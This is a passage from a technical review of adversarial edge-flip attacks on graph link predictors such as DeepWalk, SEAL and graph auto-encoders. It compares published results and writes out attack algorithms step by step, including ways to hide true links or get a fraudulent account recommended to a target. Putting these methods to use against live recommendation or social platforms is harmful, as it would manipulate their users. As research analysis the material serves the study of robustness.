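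LINE held up better than DeepWalk against the chosen flips, though its average precision was still only 0.570. Random deletions hurt it slightly more than they hurt DeepWalk, and on Citeseer the chosen deletions did only slightly more damage to it than the random ones. LINE's shorter window may explain its resistance to chosen flips. In the karate club, deleting the friendship between members 20 and 34 removes a single link from LINE's matrix and otherwise only rescales the entries for those two members. With a window of two, the same deletion also cuts a route between member 20 and each of member 34's 16 other friends, and between member 34 and each of member 20's two other friends. A longer window spreads the effect further, so a flip has more ways to affect a distant pair in DeepWalk than in LINE.

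### Changing one pair

Sun and colleagues also tried to raise or lower the score of a single pair, with 32 target pairs for each kind of attack. To raise the score of i and j by adding links that touch them, their method linked i to j's neighbours and j to i's neighbours. When it could not flip links touching i or j, it linked i's neighbours to j's neighbours. Both patterns are easy to guess, and a baseline that linked i and j to the most important nodes near them, as ranked by personalized PageRank, did about as well as the optimization. An attacker who wants a product recommended to a particular shopper may therefore not need the optimization.

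Lowering a score by adding direct links also required little optimization on Cora, where random additions could cut the similarity by as much as 0.8. Optimization was more useful in the indirect attacks, where it beat random flips on average for both additions and deletions.

Their most detailed example comes from a co-authorship network of 1,000 computer scientists, 500 from machine learning and data mining and 500 from security. It has 27,260 links within the same field and 1,014 between fields. The target pair was John C. Mitchell, from the security group, and Trevor Hastie, from the machine learning and data mining group, both at Stanford. The attacker could only delete links that touched neither man. Deleting five links lowered the pair's similarity from 0.67 to 0.37.

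That means the angle between the two vectors widened by about 20 degrees. Retraining LINE or node2vec on an unchanged graph mostly moves such angles by two degrees or less, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. But Sun and colleagues picked this single example to illustrate the method, and a typical pair could well respond less.

The method's two highest-ranked links lay on the shortest path between the targets. At least two of the five links joined people in different fields, although such links make up only 3.6% of the network. Sun and colleagues suggest that cutting these links between fields blocks the flow of information from one field to the other.

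When the attacker instead added links to damage predictions across the network, 39 of the top 40 additions joined people in different fields. A little over half of the unlinked pairs in this network cross between fields, so random choice would have given about 21. In the case studies of CNE, the most damaging additions also joined opposing camps.

This also helps explain the finding that degree and centrality don't mark harmful edges. A link between fields can join two obscure people or two famous ones. In the eigenvalue formula, an edge's effect depends on whether its two ends have opposite signs in the patterns that matter, and a node's number of links is a poor guide to its sign.

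### Does adding or deleting links do more harm?

Sun and colleagues conclude that adding edges is more powerful than deleting them, whereas Bojchevski and Günnemann found that deleting had the stronger effect in their attack on link prediction. Both groups trained DeepWalk on Cora (in slightly different versions) and measured average precision, but their experiments differ in several other respects.

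| | Sun and colleagues | Bojchevski and Günnemann |
|---|---|---|
| Links the attacker may add | any absent link outside the test set | a random sample of absent links |
| Links the attacker may delete | any existing link outside the test set | all except one protected link per node |
| How the flips are chosen | all entries move together, then rounding | each flip scored alone, best ones taken |
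| Non-links per link in the test | 1 | 3 |
| Flips on Cora | 25 to 300 | about 1,000 |
| Numbers per vector | 128 | 64 |

The sampling of additions probably matters most. Cora has about 3.9 million absent links, and in their general attack Bojchevski and Günnemann sampled 20,000 of them, or 0.5%. They don't give a separate figure for the attack on link prediction. If they used the same sample size there, the sample would have contained on average only one or two of the 300 most harmful additions. The deletions came from a nearly complete list, so the comparison is biased towards deletions.

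Their results on another network, Polblogs, support this reading. Adding 6% more links lowered node classification performance by more than 23%, while deleting links had less effect. Polblogs is small, so 20,000 candidates cover nearly 3% of its absent links, about five times the share in Cora. It is also much denser, so each node still has many links after a few deletions, which would make deletions less effective.

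A large budget also favors deletions. The best few additions do a lot of damage (25 of them lower DeepWalk's score on Cora by 0.085), but each later one does less. Over 1,000 flips, the effects of deletions can add up. Deleting that many links also removes a good part of the data the method learns from, since the average node in Cora has only five or six links.

Gupta and Chakraborty support Bojchevski and Günnemann less than they first seem to. They reported link prediction only for deletions, saying that deletions had the major impact. But they too used a random sample of absent links as candidates for addition, and their method looks for links that join or separate communities, without considering the test pairs.

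Their deletions were also weak. On Cora, 1,000 deletions lowered DeepWalk's average precision from 0.95 to 0.91 when chosen by VIKING, to 0.93 when chosen by Bojchevski and Günnemann's general attack, and to 0.92 when chosen at random. On one kind of artificial network, every set of deletions improved DeepWalk's link predictions, by 1% to 13%. Gupta and Chakraborty suspect that the network was so sparse that deletions left simpler shapes, which were easier to tell apart. A general attack on an embedding's quality may therefore harm link predictions no more than random deletions do. The large losses in Sun and colleagues' table came from an attack optimized against the test pairs themselves.

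Mara and colleagues also compared random additions with random deletions. For node classification on Citeseer, additions did more harm up to a budget of about 20% of the links, and less beyond that. For recovering the original links, deletions did slightly more harm at a budget of 20%. As the number of random additions to a Facebook graph grew, node2vec and LINE steadily lost accuracy, while most of the other methods barely changed. Mara and colleagues suggest that the false links also use up non-links that node2vec and LINE rely on as negative examples.

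The evidence favours Sun and colleagues' view that an attacker who can search all the absent links, has a small budget and knows which predictions to damage will do more harm to DeepWalk by adding links than by deleting them. Deleting may work better for an attacker with a poor list of candidates or a very large budget. Settling the question would require running both methods with the same candidates, test pairs and budgets.

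### Work since 2025

DeepRobust, a public software library, includes Bojchevski and Günnemann's 2018 attack in versions that delete links, add links, or add a large random batch of links and then delete the least useful ones. They found that the last version worked better than choosing additions directly. The library also includes DeepWalk and node2vec as target models, so testing the attack on a new network takes about ten lines of code.

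*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) reports that deleting half of all links at random lowered node classification scores by an average of 9.63 points for DeepWalk and 9.84 points for node2vec. Bojchevski and Günnemann's earlier attack lowered DeepWalk's score on Citeseer by 11.47% by deleting 13.6% of the links. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that well-chosen deletions can do as much damage as several times as many random ones.

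The closest new attack changes the weights of existing links instead of adding or removing links. In *IGA-LWP*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) attacked models that predict link weights, such as how many messages two people exchange. They trained a graph neural network, found the existing links whose weights had the largest gradients for one target, changed those weights by a fixed amount, recalculated the gradients and repeated the process. They also tested the altered networks on DeepWalk and node2vec.

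Changing edge weights avoids a difficulty shared by the older methods, which treat each edge as either present or absent. Bojchevski and Günnemann's gradient failed because a flip changes an edge all at once, and Sun and colleagues had to round fractional edges back to zeros and ones. An attacker who can change a weight slightly, for example by sending a few extra messages, can check the effect before making another small change. The attacker also doesn't have to make or break any friendship, which may make the change harder to notice.

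## How do edge-flip attacks on graph neural network link predictors work?

A graph neural network computes its node vectors from the graph each time it makes a prediction, so flipping an edge can reverse a prediction immediately, without any change to the trained weights. With CNE or DeepWalk, a flipped edge has no effect until the operator retrains the embedding. An attacker can also differentiate a graph neural network's predicted probability with respect to each entry of the adjacency matrix, which is not possible with DeepWalk because it samples random walks.

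### How far one flip reaches

The standard layer computes a node's new vector from a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors. In the sum for a node with dᵢ links, a neighbour with dₖ links has a weight of 1/√((dᵢ + 1)(dₖ + 1)). Suppose member 12 of the karate club, whose only friend is member 1, befriends member 17. Member 17 then has 38% of the total weight in member 12's sum, and member 1 has 18%. If the well-connected member 34 befriends member 17 instead, member 17 has only about 6% of the weight in member 34's sum. One added link can therefore change the vector of a node with few links much more than that of a node with many.

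The flip also changes the number of links at each of its two end nodes, which changes the weight those nodes have in their other neighbours' sums. Each layer spreads the change one link further, so with two layers, a flip can change only the vectors of nodes within two links of one of its ends.

The vectors of members 15 and 16 depend on 19 of the club's 34 members: themselves, their friends 33 and 34, and the friends of those two. The other 15 members form 105 pairs. Flipping any of these pairs, for example by deleting the friendship between members 1 and 12, leaves the prediction for members 15 and 16 unchanged.

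Retraining removes this limit because all nodes share the trained weights, and a flip anywhere in the graph can shift them. Heo and colleagues compared the direct effect of single flips in Cora with the effect of retraining, using a network that classifies nodes. The two effects were similar in size but only weakly correlated, so a flip that does a lot of damage through one may do little through the other. An attacker who doesn't know whether the operator will retrain can't be sure which flips are best.

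### The graph auto-encoder

In 2018, Chen, Shi and colleagues published what they believed to be the first adversarial attack on link prediction. Their target was the graph auto-encoder, which Kipf and Welling had proposed in 2016. A two-layer graph neural network turns the graph into a vector zᵢ for every node, and the predicted probability of a link between i and j is

pᵢⱼ = s(zᵢ · zⱼ)

The dot stands for the dot product, and s is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability is near 1 for two long vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for two at right angles, and near 0 for two long vectors that point in opposite directions.

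Chen, Shi and colleagues gave the network no information about the nodes except their identities, so its first weight matrix has one row per node, much like an embedding table. An edge flip changes which rows the network adds together, but not the values in them.

Training compares pᵢⱼ with the adjacency matrix entry for every pair of nodes. Links are rare, so the training loss multiplies the error on each link by w, the number of zeros in the matrix divided by the number of ones. In the co-authorship network NS, w is about 430.

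With this weighting, a well-fitted model gives a pair a score of 0.5 when the pair's true chance of being linked equals the overall density of the graph, which is 0.23% in NS. Chen, Shi and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a predicted link, so a pair only has to look more likely to be linked than a random pair. The cut-off therefore works here, though it would not for CNE. It also makes a false link easier to create, because the attacker doesn't have to make an unlinked pair look very likely to be linked.

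### The iterative gradient attack

For a target pair with predicted probability p and true answer Y (1 for a link, 0 for none), the attacker defines a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse:

L = −wY ln p − (1 − Y) ln(1 − p)

The attack then runs as follows:

1. Train the auto-encoder once on the original graph.
2. Differentiate L with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix. The entries aᵢⱼ and aⱼᵢ describe the same link, so average their gradients.
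3. Rule out the flips that would go the wrong way. A positive gradient means that a stronger link would raise the loss, which is useful only if the link is absent. A negative gradient is useful only if the link exists.
4. Make the remaining flip with the largest gradient.
5. Go back to step 2 with the altered graph, and stop when the budget runs out.

The weights stay fixed, so this is an evasion attack against the auto-encoder itself. As with CNE, the gradient only approximates the effect of a whole flip, but recalculating it after every flip bases the next choice on the current graph.

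Chen, Shi and colleagues also tested a version that calculates the gradient once and uses it to choose all the flips. The table gives the share of targets for which each method reversed the auto-encoder's prediction. The budget was again the target pair's total degree.

| Network | Average budget | Gradient recalculated after each flip | Gradient calculated once | Recalculated, flips touch only one target node | DICE | Random flips |
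|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS | 10 | 56% | 25% | 24% | 2% | 0% |
| Yeast | 59 | 70% | 37% | 32% | 2% | 0% |
| Facebook | 190 | 53% | 15% | 23% | 0.3% | 0% |

Recalculating the gradient about doubled the success rate on NS and Yeast (a network of interacting proteins) and more than tripled it on Facebook. Facebook also has the largest budgets, so a gradient calculated only once is used for the most flips there and can become the most outdated.

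The fifth column covers an attacker who controls one of the two accounts, such as a fraudster who wants a site to recommend him to a stranger. He can change his own links but not the stranger's. This restriction cut the success rate by more than half on every network. Chen, Shi and colleagues note that even the unrestricted attacker mostly flipped links that touch one of the two target nodes, which fits the fact that a two-layer graph neural network uses information only from nearby nodes.

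When adapted to a target pair, DICE uses half the budget to delete the two nodes' links and the other half to connect them to distant nodes. It almost never worked here. Chen and colleagues doubted that DICE suits link prediction after studying CNE, and these figures support that doubt, at least for the auto-encoder.

### How much one, two or three flips can do

Chen, Shi and colleagues also reported the success rate after only one, two or three flips, with the targets grouped by total degree:

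| Network | Flips | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–12 | 13–20 | 21–30 | Over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NS | 2 | 35.1% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 8.8% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| NS | 3 | 67.6% | 22.5% | 17.7% | 19.5% | 14.0% | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Yeast | 1 | 12.5% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yeast | 2 | 23.2% | 10.6% | 7.1% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yeast | 3 | 33.9% | 19.2% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

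(The running text of the paper attaches two of the Yeast figures to much higher degrees. The figures here follow its table.)

A single flip reversed no predictions in NS, but it reversed 12.5% of those for the lowest-degree targets in Yeast. Three flips reversed 67.6% of the predictions for the lowest-degree targets in NS and 33.9% in Yeast. These percentages match 25 of 37 targets and 19 of 56, so the groups were probably small. On Facebook, where people have far more links, three flips reversed no predictions.

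For a pair with a total degree of 2 or 3, three flips are enough to delete every link that either node has apart from the target link. The 67.6% therefore describes attacks that can replace a pair's whole surroundings, and is weak evidence about lightly edited neighbourhoods. Pairs with a total degree of 8 to 12 are a better test of light edits, and three flips reversed 19.5% of them in NS and 2.8% in Yeast.

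### SEAL and the search for common neighbours

SEAL, the model that Lin and colleagues attacked in 2020, treats link prediction as classifying small graphs. For each pair of nodes, it extracts the nodes within h links of either one and the links among them. It labels each node by its position relative to the pair. A four-layer graph neural network then uses this small graph to compute the probabilities that the pair is linked and that it is not. During training, SEAL removes any link between the two nodes, because otherwise the input would contain the answer.

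The value of h is usually 1 or 2. Some older similarity scores draw on the whole graph, such as the Katz index, which counts all the paths between two nodes and discounts the longer ones. But a theorem behind SEAL shows that many such scores can be approximated from the small graph around the pair, with an error that shrinks at least exponentially as h grows. This justifies using a small h, and it also lets an attacker ignore flips far from the target pair.

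A flip changes SEAL's input in two ways, since it changes both a link and the labels of nearby nodes. Lin and colleagues argue that this rules out the usual gradient methods, so their attacker tries the candidate flips one at a time:

1. List every flip with one end among the nodes the attacker controls and the other within h − 1 links of a target node.
2. Drop any flip that would visibly change the graph's degree distribution, which is the pattern of how many nodes have one link, two links and so on.
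3. Run SEAL on each remaining altered graph, and keep the flip that moves the prediction furthest towards the wrong answer.
4. Extract the small graph again and repeat, until the prediction reverses or the number of flips reaches the target pair's total degree.

The list in step 1 leaves out flips between two nodes that are both exactly h links away. By SEAL's definition, these flips would also change the small graph, so the full search may miss some useful ones.

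For step 2, Lin and colleagues fit a power law to the degrees before and after the flip and compare the two with a statistical test. This strict test accepts a flip only if its statistic is below 0.004, which corresponds to a p-value above 0.95. But it uses the degrees of the whole graph, and one more link on one node barely changes the degree distribution of a thousand-node graph. As written, the algorithm also compares each altered graph with the one from the step before, not with the original, so many small changes could add up.

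The full search runs SEAL many times for every flip it makes. A version that ran up to about ten times as fast considers only flips that change how many neighbours the two target nodes share, where "neighbours" includes all nodes within h links. To hide a true link, the attacker deletes links among the shared neighbours. To create a false one, the attacker links one node's neighbours to the other node's side, or adds two links at once to make an outside node a shared neighbour.

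| Network | Links per node | Full search | Common-neighbour search | Full search, 50% of nodes | Full search, 25% of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS | 3.5 | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97.5% |
| USAir | 12.8 | 96.3% | 98% | 91.3% | 66.3% |
| C. elegans | 14.5 | 87.5% | 82% | 81.3% | 72.5% |
| Polblogs | 27.4 | 82.5% | 78% | 79.3% | 69.9% |

The full search succeeded on 82.5% to 100% of targets. Success fell steadily as the number of links per node rose, even though the budget also rose. The common-neighbour search did almost as well except on NS, which suggests that SEAL relies heavily on shared neighbours and that an attacker could do a lot of damage with a simple rule.

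In the last two columns, the attacker controls a random half or quarter of the nodes. With a quarter, the attacker still succeeded on at least 66% of targets in every network. But only one end of each flip had to be a controlled node, and about 44% of all node pairs include at least one node from a random quarter. An attacker with a handful of fake accounts would have far fewer flips to choose from.

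Lin and colleagues broke down the results on USAir by the target pair's total degree, with the attacker again controlling a quarter of the nodes. The attack succeeded on 91% of pairs with a degree below 30, 65% of those between 31 and 90, and 44% of those above 90, even though the budget for the last group was at least 90 flips per target.

Lin and colleagues also show one target in NS for which a single flip changed the prediction. SEAL predicted no link between two scientists until one link was added nearby. Chen, Shi and colleagues found no target in NS that one flip could reverse, but they attacked a different model and were mainly hiding true links, while this flip made SEAL predict a false one. Lin and colleagues chose the case as an illustration and don't say how often one flip was enough.

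### Attacking the training

The attacks on the auto-encoder and SEAL do not change the trained weights. In 2025, Li and colleagues attacked the variational graph auto-encoder by altering the graph before training. This model represents each node as a distribution, with a mean vector and a spread, instead of a single vector. A penalty, again a KL divergence, keeps these distributions close to a standard bell curve.

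The attacker knows the graph, the nodes' features and the type of model the operator uses, but not the model's exact design or settings. They therefore train their own variational auto-encoder on the same graph as a stand-in. After each round of training, they add the loss on the target pair to a running total. At the end, they differentiate the total with respect to the adjacency matrix to get what Li and colleagues call a meta-gradient.

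If θ stands for the weights after a given round, the weights themselves depend on the graph A, because every earlier update used it. The derivative of that round's loss therefore has two parts:

dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ)(dθ/dA)

The first part is the direct effect of the flip, which the iterative gradient attack also uses, and the second is the flip's effect on training. Heo and colleagues found the two effects similar in size and weakly correlated, so a poisoning attacker who used only the first part would choose many flips badly.

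The attacker then makes the flips with the largest meta-gradients, within a budget of 1% to 5% of the links in the graph, and the operator trains on the altered graph. Li and colleagues don't recalculate the gradient between flips, whereas Chen, Shi and colleagues do. The table gives the range of success rates over three citation networks and three budgets, with only 20 attempts for each combination.

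| Attack | Hiding a true link | Creating a false link |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-gradient attack of Li and colleagues | 40–50% | 90–100% |
| Earlier meta-gradient attack, designed for node classifiers | 35–45% | 60–70% |
| Projected gradient descent | 35–40% | 55–65% |
| DICE | 30–40% | 50–65% |
| Iterative gradient attack | 25–35% | 45–60% |
| Random rewiring | 10–15% | 15–20% |

With every method, creating false links was easier than hiding true ones. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the tables consistently show this pattern, and the conclusion lists hiding links as the attack's weakness.

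Li and colleagues compare the difference to social life, where it is easier to make a new acquaintance than to end an old relationship. There are also more mechanical reasons. A sparse graph has hundreds of times as many absent links as existing ones, so an attacker has far more links to add than to delete. Most of the flips were additions, and with the 5% budget the altered version of Cora had 168 more links than the original. The attacker also can't change the nodes' features, which for Cora are the words in each paper, so two papers with similar words may still look related after their shared citations are removed. If the operator's model weights links as heavily as the one in Chen, Shi and colleagues' experiment, the low bar for predicting a link would also contribute to the difference.

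The larger budgets helped little. On Cora, increasing the budget from about 54 flips to about 271 raised the success rate for hiding a link from 45% to 50%, or one more target out of 20. A few dozen flips probably achieve almost all the effect that flips can have on a single pair. The budget mattered more when the attacker tried to lower the model's accuracy on a whole test set.

The iterative gradient attack did no better than DICE here, although it did much better in the experiments of Chen, Shi and colleagues. One likely reason is that the attack ignores retraining. The two studies also used different networks, budgets and node features, so we can't tell from this comparison how much retraining alone matters.

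### Changing weights instead of links

Pu and colleagues adapted the iterative gradient attack to models that predict how strong a link is. They changed the weights of existing links without flipping any edges. They attacked a graph neural network that uses attention, meaning it learns how much each neighbour should count.

The attacker could change the weights of a number of links equal to half the target pair's total degree. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true weights, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

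| Network | No attack | Random changes, any links | Attack on any links | Attack on links of one target node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm neurons | 0.42 | 0.41 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Roundworm metabolism | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.04 |
| Co-authorships | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Student messages | 0.52 | 0.49 | −0.22 | −0.12 |

The negative correlations are less dramatic than they look, because they arise much as an AUC of 0 does in a targeted attack. The attacker pushes each prediction away from its true value, so strong links tend to look weak and weak ones strong. The typical error, which is easier to interpret, rose from 0.19 to 0.32 for the neurons and from 0.07 to 0.11 for the co-authorships, on a scale from 0 to 1.

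Restricting the attacker to the links of one target node did little to weaken the attack, and on the co-authorship network the restricted attack did slightly more damage. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the links with large gradients in that network lying close to the target. The algorithm does not prevent the attacker from changing the same link several times, so the changes may be large even when few links are altered.

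### Graphs that change over time

Much of the other recent work concerns temporal graph neural networks, which predict who will interact with whom next. Each link has a time stamp, and many of these models keep a memory for each node and update it after each interaction. Researchers usually evaluate the models by mean reciprocal rank. A prediction scores 1 if the model ranks the true partner first among the candidates, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth, and the measure is the average of these scores.

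Time also limits a flip's reach. Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoReTTA* that an altered link soon loses influence as new interactions arrive, and that the attacker can't see future interactions. Their attack poisons the training data in two steps. It first removes the links that matter most by a simple measure, such as a version of PageRank that follows links only in the order they occurred. It then replaces them with false links between nodes that were active at about the same time but had never interacted, while keeping each node's number of links about the same.

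This method needs no stand-in model, and it lowered the mean reciprocal rank by an average of 29% across four datasets and four models. However, the main comparison used a budget of 30% of the links, many times the share that Li and colleagues allowed. On a dataset of Wikipedia edits, removing important links without replacing them did about as much damage as the full method.

Jeon, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, did train a stand-in model. Their attack targets nodes that are gaining links quickly or that lie on many shortest paths between other nodes. Around these nodes, it deletes links that the stand-in rates as likely and adds ones rated very unlikely. The mean reciprocal rank fell by 36% in the test with the largest drop. The 29% for Pal and colleagues is an average, so comparing the two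 figures doesn't show which attack is stronger.

Both are poisoning attacks that aim to make predictions worse in general, not for a chosen pair. *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (2024) covers the case in which the model is already trained and the attacker can't see inside it. The attacker uses reinforcement learning, a method that learns by trial and error from rewards, to choose which changes to make, with limits on the number of changes and on contact with the model. The attack worked against three predictors.

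### Graph transformers

A graph transformer lets every node draw on every other node within a single layer, so the number of layers does not limit how far a flip reaches. The model gets information about the graph's links partly from inputs that describe each node's position, such as the length of the shortest path between two nodes. A single new link can change many of these inputs. If members 1 and 34 of the karate club became friends, the distance between members 12 and 34 would drop from three links to two, and the same would happen to many other pairs.

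These inputs make gradients harder to compute because shortest-path lengths are whole numbers and don't change smoothly. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, solved this by allowing partial links and treating a link of strength 0.1 as ten times as long as a full one. A weak link then shortens hardly any paths, and distances change gradually as it strengthens. For inputs based on the graph's eigenvectors, they used the same kind of first-order estimate that Bojchevski and Günnemann used against DeepWalk.

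The tests covered five graph transformers with fixed weights. On networks of people sharing news stories, where the task was to detect fake news, changing 2% of the links could halve a model's accuracy. An ordinary graph neural network was more robust than some of the transformers on this task. On artificial graphs made of clusters, the transformers were more robust than the ordinary network when the attacker could change only a few links. A model that uses information from more distant nodes is therefore not always easier to fool. All these tests involved classifying nodes or whole graphs, not predicting links.

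Transformers built for link prediction may respond differently to an edge flip. *Plain Transformers are Surprisingly Powerful Link Predictors* (2026) argues that many of the position inputs used in graph transformers are impractical for link prediction because they require computation in advance or over the entire graph. Its model, PENCIL, reads only a sample of the neighbourhood around each candidate pair, much as SEAL reads a small graph. A flip that leaves the sample unchanged can't affect the prediction unless the model is retrained. Inside the sample, attention can carry the effect of a flip from any node to any other in one layer.

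## Which link predictors are easiest to fool?

In the largest side-by-side test, similarity scores were the easiest link predictors to fool and a graph auto-encoder was the hardest, with DeepWalk and node2vec in between. Graph neural networks aren't always hard to fool, though, since another one, SEAL, gave the wrong answer for every target on one of the same networks.

### One set of flips, seven predictors

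Chen, Shi and colleagues chose flips using the auto-encoder's gradients, then tested DeepWalk, node2vec and four similarity scores on the altered networks. An attack transfers if flips chosen to fool one model also fool another. Attackers who don't know which predictor a site runs have to rely on transfer.

Two of the scores are new to this report. Resource allocation adds up 1/(number of friends) for each friend the two nodes share, like Adamic-Adar without the logarithm. The local random walk scores two nodes by how likely a short random walk from one is to reach the other. The table gives the share of true links that each attack hid when it could flip as many links as the target pair's total degree.

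| Predictor | Gradient flips: NS | Yeast | Facebook | DICE: NS | Yeast | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph auto-encoder | 56% | 70% | 53% | 2% | 2% | 0.3% |
| DeepWalk | 77% | 96% | 100% | 50% | 77% | 100% |
| node2vec | 71% | 96% | 100% | 44% | 77% | 100% |
| Common neighbours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| Resource allocation | 96% | 99% | 100% | 92% | 98% | 91% |
| Katz index | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 98% | 81% |
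| Local random walk, 3 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 97% | 93% |

The gradient flips did worst against the auto-encoder, the only model whose workings the attacker knew. DICE, which uses no model, also did far worse against the auto-encoder than against any other predictor.

The embeddings may be even weaker than the table suggests. On NS, when the attacker could change the links of only one of the two target nodes, success rose from 77% to 100% against DeepWalk and from 71% to 96% against node2vec. Chen, Shi and colleagues explain that the flips then concentrate on one node and change its surroundings more. But a restriction can't help an attacker who already chooses the best flips, so many of the unrestricted flips must have been poor choices against DeepWalk. An attacker who designed flips for DeepWalk would probably do better.

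Some of the embedding figures seem to rest on few targets. DeepWalk's 96% on Yeast is consistent with 25 of 26 targets, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at about 80%. The auto-encoder's 70% is consistent with 203 of 292, with an interval that ends at about 75%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. On NS, node2vec's 71% is consistent with 20 of 28, and its lead over the auto-encoder's 56% could be due to chance.

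### What counted as a predicted link

The attacks targeted different links for different predictors. On NS, the percentages are consistent with a test set of 274 hidden links. Before the attack, the auto-encoder identified all 274 and common neighbours only 132, and the attacks on each predictor seem to have targeted only the links it had identified. On Yeast, the average budget was 26 flips for the local random walk's targets and 71 for the auto-encoder's, so the local random walk's targets were less connected pairs.

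The similarity scores were also tested on a harder task. Chen, Shi and colleagues note that the task was to pick out the hidden links from all unlinked pairs, of which NS has more than a million, while the learned methods were tested on only a small sample. In a list of more than a million pairs, even a small drop in a link's score can push it out of the top.

The auto-encoder, by contrast, predicts a link for any pair that looks more likely to be linked than a random pair. Its accuracy on NS was 100%, but its AUC was 0.996. If it had classified every link and non-link correctly, every link would have scored above every non-link, and the AUC would have been 1. The accuracy figure therefore probably counts only true links and doesn't show how many false ones the model predicted. The low threshold also makes true links harder to hide, and this experiment tested only hiding.

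### Did the auto-encoder keep its old weights?

DeepWalk has to learn new vectors from the altered network. Similarity scores have no learned parameters and are recomputed from that network. But Chen, Shi and colleagues do not mention retraining the auto-encoder. Their algorithm trains it once, on the original network, and they describe the altered network as its new input, which suggests that it kept its old weights.

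The auto-encoder's old weights could protect it. Its first weight matrix has a row for each node, learned while the original links were in place. If an attacker deletes the only friendship of member 12 in the karate club, the auto-encoder computes member 12's vector from that member's own row, which may still place member 12 near the old friend. A retrained DeepWalk loses this information because every walk that starts at member 12 now stays there.

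Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, measured how much an attack's effect can depend on whether the model is retrained. Their attack, often called Metattack, chooses flips that disrupt the training of a graph neural network that classifies nodes. When they changed 25% of the links in a version of Cora, accuracy fell only from 85% to 83% with weights trained on the original network, but to 40% after retraining on the altered one.

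That is an extreme case, since Zügner and Günnemann chose their flips to derail training. Flips chosen to fool fixed weights could do less damage after retraining. Li and colleagues retrained a variational auto-encoder after attacking it with the gradient method of Chen, Shi and colleagues, and the attack hid only 25% to 35% of the target links. They also used different networks and budgets, so retraining may not explain the lower figure. Without a test that retrains the auto-encoder on the same altered networks, we can't tell whether its 53% to 70% would rise or fall.

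### A transfer test with poisoning

Sun and colleagues compared five methods on Cora and Citeseer: DeepWalk, LINE, node2vec, the variational graph auto-encoder and spectral clustering, which takes each node's vector from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph. They added or deleted 200 links and measured how far each method's average precision fell. The auto-encoder's fell the least. Flips designed for DeepWalk transferred better than flips designed for the other methods, and additions did more harm than deletions.

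Since this was a poisoning attack, the auto-encoder presumably trained on the altered network, like the other methods. Its good result is therefore unlikely to come from weights learned before the alteration, so it is better evidence of robustness than the test by Chen, Shi and colleagues.

It still has two weaknesses. Sun and colleagues derived attacks only for DeepWalk and LINE, so none was designed for the auto-encoder. They also ran the auto-encoder with its default settings, and if those included the words in each paper, it had information that edge flips could not change.

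Embeddings also differ among themselves. LINE lost less than DeepWalk when Sun and colleagues aimed at each of them directly.

### Flips made for SEAL

Lin and colleagues tested whether an attack aimed at SEAL transfers to other link predictors. They altered graphs using their faster search, which changes how many neighbours the two target nodes share, then scored the same altered graphs with nine other predictors. The table shows the AUC before and after the attack for six of them. The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, in the last row, is a learned method that compares the small graphs around pairs of nodes.

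| Predictor | USAir | NS | C. elegans | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 0.967 → 0.002 | 0.987 → 0.000 | 0.872 → 0.233 | 0.940 → 0.277 |
| Common neighbours | 0.926 → 0.139 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.834 → 0.263 | 0.908 → 0.564 |
| Jaccard coefficient | 0.902 → 0.346 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.782 → 0.094 | 0.859 → 0.151 |
| Adamic-Adar | 0.943 → 0.591 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.849 → 0.187 | 0.913 → 0.510 |
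| Katz index | 0.910 → 0.780 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.849 → 0.300 | 0.919 → 0.590 |
| Preferential attachment | 0.843 → 0.827 | 0.631 → 0.178 | 0.745 → 0.703 | 0.899 → 0.881 |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel | 0.960 → 0.517 | 0.982 → 0.467 | 0.880 → 0.508 | 0.929 → 0.500 |

The second figure in each cell probably comes from the small sets of targets that SEAL had predicted correctly, which would exaggerate the drops in the way described earlier for SEAL's own AUC. Comparing the rows is more useful. All nine other predictors kept a higher AUC than SEAL on USAir, but four of them fell below it on the roundworm network.

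Preferential attachment withstood the attacks on three of the four networks. Lin and colleagues suspect this is because it uses only the number of links each target node has, not who its neighbours are. In the karate club, adding a friendship between members 20 and 33 lowers the Adamic-Adar score of members 1 and 34 but leaves their preferential attachment score at 272.

NS is the exception, although the paper says generally that the attack failed to transfer to this score. To create a false link, the attack sometimes gives a target node a new neighbour, which raises the score by half if the node had two links but by less than 4% if it had 27. Scientists in NS have 3.5 links on average, which probably explains why the attack affected the score so much more there.

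Preferential attachment isn't safe just because it withstands flips designed to fool SEAL. An attacker who knew that a site used preferential attachment could raise the score of members 1 and 34 to 289 by giving member 1 any one new friend. A low success rate in a transfer test may only mean that the two predictors rely on different parts of the graph.

### Are graph neural networks sturdier?

On the NS dataset, Lin and colleagues reversed 100% of SEAL's predictions, while Chen, Shi and colleagues reversed 56% of the auto-encoder's. Both attacks used total degree as the budget for link changes. SEAL kept its original weights after the links were changed, and the auto-encoder probably did too.

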